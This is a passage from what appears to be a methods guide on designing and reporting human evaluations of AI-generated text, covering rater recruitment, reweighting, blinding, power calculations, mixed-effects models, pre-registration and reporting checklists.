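The simplest fix is to say whose opinion the study measured. "Five members of the laboratory that built the system gave its proposals an average of 5.4" is true whatever other people think. It also helps to report groups separately, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did. If they had pooled the verdicts on the quality of prompted text, with three experts and 19 general readers per pair, the AI text would have won about 53% of choices, which looks like a near-tie even though neither group thought the texts were about equal. With more experts in the pool, the average would have favoured the human writers.

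If the claim covers a wider population, the team can divide that population into groups, called strata, and recruit from each. The DICES researchers combined three age groups with four ethnic groups and aimed for ten people in each of the 12 combinations. They ended up with 49 people in the youngest age group, 28 in the middle one and 27 in the oldest. D3CODE had a target of at least 15% of raters aged 50 or older in every region, but in sub-Saharan Africa only 10% were. Recruiters should expect such gaps and approach more people than they need from hard-to-reach groups.

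A small team that can't fill 12 strata can still recruit its five raters from five institutions instead of from a single one. If that lowers the correlation between their errors from 0.5 to 0.1, the effective panel size rises from 1.7 to 3.6 with no extra reading.

### Reweighting the ratings

When the groups on a panel are in the wrong proportions, researchers can give each rater a weight:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the panel

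Suppose the invented team recruits eight academics and two reviewers from funding agencies, and wants both groups to count equally. Each academic gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and each funding reviewer gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. If the academics' average is 5.6 and the funding reviewers' is 4.2, the plain average of all ten is 5.3 and the weighted average is 4.9.

The correction makes the result less certain, because two raters now carry half the total weight. A standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is 6.4 here, so the ten raters give about as much precision as 6.4 equally weighted ones. With nine academics and one funding reviewer it would be 3.6. With no funding reviewers, weighting can't help. *proxymate* (2026), a framework for checking automatic measurements against human labels,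 uses the effective sample size this way. If the sample and the target population differ too much, it recommends collecting more labels from the missing groups or narrowing the population the claim covers.

Weighting gets harder when raters and texts differ in many ways at once, since the weights themselves become guesses. Guerdan and colleagues combine it with prediction. They ask an AI model to rate each output as if it were a person with a given background, which they call a persona rating. They then train a statistical model to predict real human ratings from the persona ratings, the raters' characteristics and the text. The estimate has two parts:

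estimate = average predicted rating in the target population + weighted average of (actual rating − predicted rating) among the real raters

If the predictions for the target population average 4.6, and the real raters' weighted scores average 0.3 higher than predicted, the estimate is 4.9. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate can be accurate if either the predictions or the weights are good. If both are poor, it can still be wrong.

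The researchers tested it in simulations where they knew the right answer. The table shows how often a 95% confidence interval contained that answer, averaged over many levels of bias. The DICES ratings come from real people. The ratings for PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, come from GPT-5 standing in for people.

| Method | DICES | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the ratings | 0% | 0% |
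| Weighting alone | 7% | 0% |
| Persona ratings alone | 0% | 0% |
| Doubly robust method | 86% | 93% |

Weighting alone could increase the error. On PRISM, where ratings ran from 1 to 100, the plain average was off by 1.3 points and the weighted average by 25.5, because a few ratings had received enormous weights. The doubly robust method was off by 0.5. Its 95% intervals still contained the true value less than 95% of the time on both datasets, and far less on DICES.

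All these corrections assume that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same output alike, whether or not they are on the panel. Guerdan and colleagues call this the assumption of no concept drift. It fails for the invented team because an outside researcher of the same age, degree and field doesn't share the colleagues' loyalty to the system or their habit of reading its proposals. The method also needs far more data than the team has. The DICES simulations used 300 conversations with 25 ratings each. Five colleagues' ratings contain no information about how outsiders differ from them, so the team has to recruit some outsiders before it can weight the ratings.

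## What a sounder design requires

Outside raters would fix only one weakness of the invented study. A full redesign starts with the claim the study is meant to support, because that determines what to compare and whom to recruit.

### The claim in one sentence

"Our system writes expert-level proposals" leaves open which experts the team means and who is judging. A testable version would be:

> On topics in our field, experienced grant reviewers would score our system's proposals, on average, no more than half a point lower than proposals that postdoctoral researchers write in two weeks.

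The half point, on the scale from 1 to 7, is an equivalence margin, which the team has to fix before it sees any scores. The rest of the sentence names three target populations, and the team needs a way to sample each of them:

- **Outputs.** The claim covers any proposal that this version of the system would write on topics in the field. The team draws 40 topics at random from funding agencies' recent calls for proposals. Using someone else's list keeps the team from favouring topics that its system handles well.
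- **Human authors.** These are postdoctoral researchers in the field. The team advertises at many universities instead of asking its own postdocs.
- **Raters.** These are people who have reviewed for a funding agency in the past three years. The team invites at most two from any institution, to limit the bias they share.

### The human-written proposals

Each topic needs one human proposal and one AI proposal, so the team recruits 40 authors and gives each a random topic from those they feel able to write about. If five people wrote eight proposals each, the human average would depend heavily on those five. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) had this problem. It compared advice for people with diabetes from specialists and from an AI system built on GPT-5.1. Six specialists wrote all 144 human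 answers, and their styles varied a lot, with one averaging 40 words per answer and another 191.

People and AI systems should work under the same conditions where possible. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* lists the conditions to match as the instructions, any worked examples, the response format and access to tools. Time and pay can't be matched, since the system needs only minutes and no fee, so the time and pay given to people should suit the claim being tested. At the $300 per proposal that Si and colleagues paid, 40 proposals would cost $12,000, plus prizes for the best ones to encourage effort.

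The team also needs a rule about AI help, or some authors would use it and others wouldn't. Jaffe and Sherburn gave all their human experts the same AI model to write code, but didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. A ban is harder to enforce when people write at home for two weeks. If the team allows AI help, it has to change the claim to "proposals that postdoctoral researchers write with AI assistance".

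### Drawing and disguising the outputs

The system writes one proposal per topic, and the team uses it regardless of quality, unless the claim includes selecting the best of several.

A sounder design puts human and AI proposals into one template with a fixed length, such as 900 to 1,000 words. A recommended length isn't enough. Guo and colleagues suggested that specialists write 150 to 250 words, but the specialists averaged 73 words, while the AI answers averaged 211. The same six specialists rated the answers without seeing labels and never scored their own. They still identified the source correctly in 80.7% of ratings, or 87.5% of those in which they made a definite guess.

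The AI answers scored 4.37 out of 5 and the specialists' answers 3.58. Some of that gap may come from raters recognising the source. Guo and colleagues found no sign that length explained the gap when they adjusted for word count. But the answers from five of the six specialists averaged only about 49 words, so the study has few long human answers to compare with the AI's.

The invented team should also run a blinding check and report the results. Someone who didn't write the rating software should check that it shows the right files, because replications of published studies have found this kind of error.

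### Who reads which proposals

Each rater should read the same number of proposals from each condition, though not every rater has to read every proposal. Otherwise, a strict rater who gets mostly human proposals will pull the human average down. If each rater also reads both proposals on a topic, the topic's difficulty cancels out in the comparison.

Suppose 20 raters each read proposals on ten topics. The team splits the 40 topics at random into four sets of ten and assigns five raters from different institutions to each set. Every rater reads ten AI proposals and ten human ones, and every proposal gets five ratings. The team shuffles the order separately for each rater. It keeps the two proposals on a topic apart, so that raters are less likely to compare them directly and work out which one the AI wrote.

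### The pilot

The number of raters the team needs depends on how much the raters differ, which the team doesn't know yet. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, lists a pilot as one of the steps to complete before the main run. In this team's pilot, five reviewers could each score both proposals on ten topics, which would take 50 hours.

The earlier formula for the standard error uses three quantities: how much raters differ in their preference for AI proposals (*a*), how much the AI system's lead varies between topics (*b*), and the noise in a single rating (*s*). To estimate *a*, the team calculates each rater's average difference between AI and human scores. Suppose the variance of the five averages is 0.65. Each average covers only ten topics, so some of that variance is noise. If the noise in a single difference has a variance of 2.88, it adds 2.88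 / 10 = 0.29 to the variance of the averages. Subtracting this leaves *a*² = 0.36, so *a* = 0.6. The same calculation with topic averages gives *b*.

The pilot raters have to come from the target population, because colleagues probably agree more than strangers do. Even then, the pilot's estimate of *a* is rough. If the true value were 1.0 instead of 0.6, a study with 20 raters and 40 topics would have a standard error of 0.26 instead of 0.19.

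### Choosing the numbers

With *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.8 and *s* = 1.2, as before, 20 raters who all read both proposals on 40 topics give

standard error = √(0.36/20 + 0.64/40 + 2.88/800) = 0.19

A design with five raters and 20 topics gave 0.36. The improvement takes 20 × 40 × 2 = 1,600 ratings, or 800 hours at half an hour each. Each of the 20 reviewers would have to spend a full 40-hour week on it, and few would agree to do that.

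When raters divide the topics among themselves, only the last part of the formula changes. The 800 becomes the total number of times a rater reads a pair of proposals on one topic. The last column below shows the approximate chance, to the nearest 5%, that the study would support the team's claim if AI and human proposals were equally good. The study supports the claim if the lower end of the 90% confidence interval for the difference is above −0.5.

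| Raters | Topics each rater reads | Ratings | Total hours | Standard error | Chance of supporting the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | all 20 | 200 | 100 | 0.36 | 35% |
| 20 | all 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 0.19 | 80% |
| 20 | 20 of 40 | 800 | 400 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 20 | 10 of 40 | 400 | 200 | 0.22 | 70% |
| 20 | 4 of 40 | 160 | 80 | 0.26 | 60% |
| 30 | 8 of 40 | 480 | 240 | 0.20 | 80% |

If each of the 20 raters reads ten topics instead of 40, the team saves 600 hours of reading and the standard error rises by only about 0.03. Twenty raters reading for 80 hours in total would still give a more precise answer than five reading for 100 hours in total, although the team would need 40 human proposals instead of 20. The design in the last row is the best value, because 30 raters who read for eight hours each do about as well as 20 who read for 40 hours each. At $25 per rating, their fees would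 be $12,000 instead of $40,000.

Dividing the work makes the scores of single proposals less reliable. If one rating has a reliability of 0.23, as novelty ratings did in the study by Si and colleagues, averaging 20 ratings gives a reliability of 0.86 and averaging six gives 0.64. The lower reliability matters only if the team also wants to pick the best proposals to fund. Finding 30 qualified reviewers may also be harder than finding 20.

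For less regular designs, the team can use simulation. *simr*, a package for the statistics program R, simulates studies that researchers will analyse with a mixed-effects model. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), which tests AI judges of simulated counselling, used it to run 1,000 simulations after the data were collected, and treats the result only as descriptive. Simulation is most useful before the study, when the team can still change the numbers.

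### The mixed-effects model

The analysis has to treat both raters and topics as samples. If rater *i* scores the proposal from condition *c* on topic *j*, the model is

score = μ + β·x + rᵢ + tⱼ + Aᵢ·x + Bⱼ·x + e

where *x* is 1 for an AI proposal and 0 for a human one. Here is how the parts might add up to one score:

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Average score of human proposals | 5.0 |
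| β·x | Condition effect: the AI system's average lead | +0.3 |
| rᵢ | How lenient this rater is | +0.7 |
| tⱼ | How easy this topic is | +0.2 |
| Aᵢ·x | This rater's additional liking for AI proposals | +0.4 |
| Bⱼ·x | The AI system's additional lead or deficit on this topic | −0.5 |
| e | Noise | −0.1 |
| Score | | 6.0 |

The team wants to know β. *A* and *B* don't cancel in the comparison as leniency and topic difficulty do, because they apply only to AI proposals. Their spreads are the *a* and *b* of the formula. In R's *lme4* package, the model is

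`score ~ condition + (condition | rater) + (condition | topic)`

Many researchers leave out *A* and *B*. *ScholarEval* (2025), which compares two AI tools for assessing research ideas, used a mixed-effects model because each expert contributed several ideas and some experts rate more strictly than others. But a rater's strictness doesn't show whether that rater prefers one condition. Guo and colleagues' model also allowed for strict raters and difficult cases, but not for differences in how much raters like AI answers. It estimated the AI system's lead at 0.78 points (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.87).

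That interval is probably too narrow. Suppose the six raters' preferences for AI answers varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. That alone would add 0.3² / 6 to the variance, widening the interval to roughly 0.4 to 1.1. The AI answers would still be clearly ahead, but by a much less certain margin.

The statistical model needs enough raters to estimate how much preferences vary between them. With only five, the software may estimate the variation as zero, which makes the interval too narrow.

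### Pre-registration

A pre-registration is a plan that researchers file publicly, with a date, before they collect data. It keeps the team from trying several analyses and reporting the one it likes best. The invented team's plan would state:

- the claim, with the margin of half a point
- the main measure, which is the overall score from 1 to 7
- the number of raters and topics, and when recruitment stops
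- the rules for excluding raters, such as anyone who completes less than half of their reviews
- the statistical model
- the result that would count against the claim, which is a 90% interval that extends below −0.5

If the team ran the version with 30 raters and the AI proposals scored 0.1 points lower than the human ones, with a standard error of 0.20, the 90% interval would run from −0.44 to 0.24. The claim would hold, though narrowly.

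*STREAM (ChemBio)* similarly requires AI developers who test models for dangerous knowledge to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

Researchers can change a plan if they disclose the change, so that readers can judge whether it matters. For *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic papers that test AI models, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) registered one AI model to extract data from the papers. They later switched to another, partly because of cost, and listed the switch among their deviations.

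### Two studies with small budgets

In *A Confederacy of Models*, Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2023) ran a controlled comparison with volunteers. Twelve AI models and five creative-writing students wrote stories about Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of a comic novel, fighting a pterodactyl. Each model wrote five and each student wrote one, for 65 in all. Ten raters, also creative-writing students, scored the stories out of 10 on ten criteria.

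The researchers sorted the stories into five groups of 13, each with one story from every model and one by a human, and each rater read one group. Each rater scored every model and the human condition exactly once, so differences in raters' leniency couldn't favour any of them. The AI stories averaged 379 words, so each rater had only about 5,000 words to read. The researchers removed titles and introductory remarks, made the paragraph format uniform and gave the stories random codes.

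GPT-4's stories averaged 80.2 out of 100 and the human stories 70.1. With ten scores for each, the difference was not statistically significant, nor did the next five models differ significantly from the humans. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% interval for GPT-4's lead runs from about −3 to 23 points. The researchers pointed out that the test had low power, then counted each of the 100 marks per source as a data point, which made GPT-4 significantly better than the humans (p = 0.00031). But one rater's ten marks for the same story are far from independent, so that p-value is much too small. Without collecting more data, the researchers could have subtracted each rater's human score from their GPT-4 score and analysed the ten differences.

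The study also has limits that no analysis could remove. It used a single prompt, so it can't show whether the models would do as well on another story. The human stories came from five students. The paper thanks ten volunteers for writing and grading the stories, which suggests that the writers were also raters. If so, writers could have recognised their own stories unless the researchers gave those to other raters. Still, the study made a better comparison with ten volunteers and an evening's reading than the invented team made in fifty hours.

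A study on a modest budget can still calculate its sample size in advance. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) tested whether doctors would give similar scores when using a nine-part form to rate AI summaries of patient records. Before starting, the researchers calculated that they needed at least five raters to complete 84 evaluations each, for 80% power and a precision of 0.1.

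Three senior doctors tested drafts of the form until they agreed on its wording. The raters then had a live training session with three example cases and scored three more for practice. Seven doctors completed 779 evaluations. A typical evaluation took about 10 or 11 minutes, so 84 would take one rater about 15 hours.

The average of five raters' scores had a reliability of 0.87. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that implies about 0.57 for one rater, which fits the Krippendorff's alpha of 0.575 in the paper. These figures probably overstate the form's reliability, because the researchers had AI models write some deliberately bad summaries, which widened the range of quality.

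The study's sample size was right for measuring agreement between raters, but the study doesn't show that AI summaries are as good as doctors' summaries, because it included no human-written ones. A team making that comparison has to calculate its sample size for the difference between AI and human-written summaries.

### What to fix first

The invented team may have money for only a few changes. They are listed here in order of priority, with prices from the study by Si and colleagues:

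| Priority | Change | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add human-written proposals | $3,000 for ten, and no more reading if the team drops ten AI proposals |
| 2 | Hide the source | A few hours of formatting |
| 3 | Recruit raters outside the laboratory | $2,500 for 100 ratings |
| 4 | Publish every rater's average | None |
| 5 | Narrow the claim to the opinion of these five raters | None |

Human proposals come first because without them readers can't tell whether 5.4 is a good score. Hiding each proposal's source comes next because otherwise the raters' loyalty to their own system could explain the whole difference in scores. Outside raters come third because they help only if they have human proposals to compare with the system's and don't know which are which.

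The last two changes cost nothing, so the team should make them regardless of the others, even if it has already collected the ratings. They rank low because they reveal the study's weaknesses without fixing them. Reporting the five averages, which range from 4.4 to 6.1, would show readers how much the raters differ.

With the first three changes, five outside raters would each score ten AI and ten human proposals. The standard error of the difference would be 0.44, so the AI system's lead would have to exceed about one point to be significant. If ten raters each scored half as many proposals, the standard error would fall to 0.40.

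### Reporting standards

Several groups have published lists of what researchers should report. The lists cover different parts of an evaluation, so the hypothetical team could use more than one.

**The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS)** covers the rating study itself. Shimorina and Belz (2021), in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*, introduced it as a form that researchers fill in for each experiment, and Belz and Thomson (2024), in *HEDS 3.0*, updated it. It has questions on:

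- how many outputs raters saw, and whether a random process or a person chose them
- what power analysis the researchers did, with its result and code
- how many raters there were, how the researchers recruited and trained them, and whether they were experts
- whether the researchers already knew any raters, or were raters themselves
- the exact question and scale that raters saw, separately for each quality they judged
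- whether the researchers pre-registered the design

For the original invented study, the HEDS form would show that the researchers knew all the raters and did no power analysis. The form also has room for human-written outputs, but its questions about systems, outputs and raters don't require researchers to explain why they didn't include any.

***STREAM (ChemBio)*** fills that gap. AI developers who use a human baseline have to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited, and disclose likely sources of bias, such as experts who all come from one research group. They also have to report the human scores, how long participants had and what resources they could use. For full credit, they must add the uncertainty of the scores, how they motivated participants and how much time participants spent on a typical question. A reader would want to know all of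 this about the 40 postdocs.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently, and a few were missing from all three.

**VERSIO-AI** covers the AI system. Gringras and Salahshoor propose it as a checklist of 13 items, of which three are essential:

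- the exact version of the model
- the level of AI capability that the paper makes claims about
- whether the model's reasoning mode was on

Reporting all three takes about two sentences. An audit of 18,574 papers found that only 18.4% of the full texts examined gave the date of the evaluation, and that an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. The typical paper also tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. A reader who knows neither the version nor the date can't tell whether a weak result applies to current systems.

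The invented team could write: "We tested version 2.3 of our system, with reasoning on, between 5 and 9 October 2026. Our conclusions apply to this version only."

### Why a complete checklist doesn't make a good study

A team can fill in every field of a form truthfully and still have a poor study. For example, the original invented team could report fully and accurately that it used five raters from its own laboratory, included no human proposals and did no power analysis.

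Medical researchers have debated for longer than AI researchers whether reporting checklists can measure a study's quality. Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*, argue that checklists are guidance for writing. Puljak (2019), in *Reporting checklists are used as measurement tools for assessing quality*, acknowledges having used one to score the reporting of clinical trials, although nobody had validated it for that purpose. Puljak also accepts the criticism that a total score gives every item equal weight. In an evaluation of AI outputs, such a total would count a missing human control the same as a missing web link. *STREAM (ChemBio)* states that it addresses the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation.

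Checklists also take time. Shimorina and Belz (2022) describe completing the datasheet as substantial work. Belz and Thomson accept that it takes effort, but argue that it gets easier with each use and that the benefits far outweigh the effort.

Evidence that checklists improve the research itself is weak. *Guidance for Developers of Health Research Reporting Guidelines*, from 2010, cites growing evidence that guidelines are associated with better reporting, but calls the idea that they also improve study design a "growing anecdotal belief" that needs formal research.

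Filling in the datasheet is more likely to improve a study's design if researchers do it beforehand, as Belz and Thomson recommend. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) notes that researchers can complete most of it then. If the invented team had to write "none" under power analysis before recruiting anyone, it could still do the calculation and find more raters, whereas after the study it could only report the omission.
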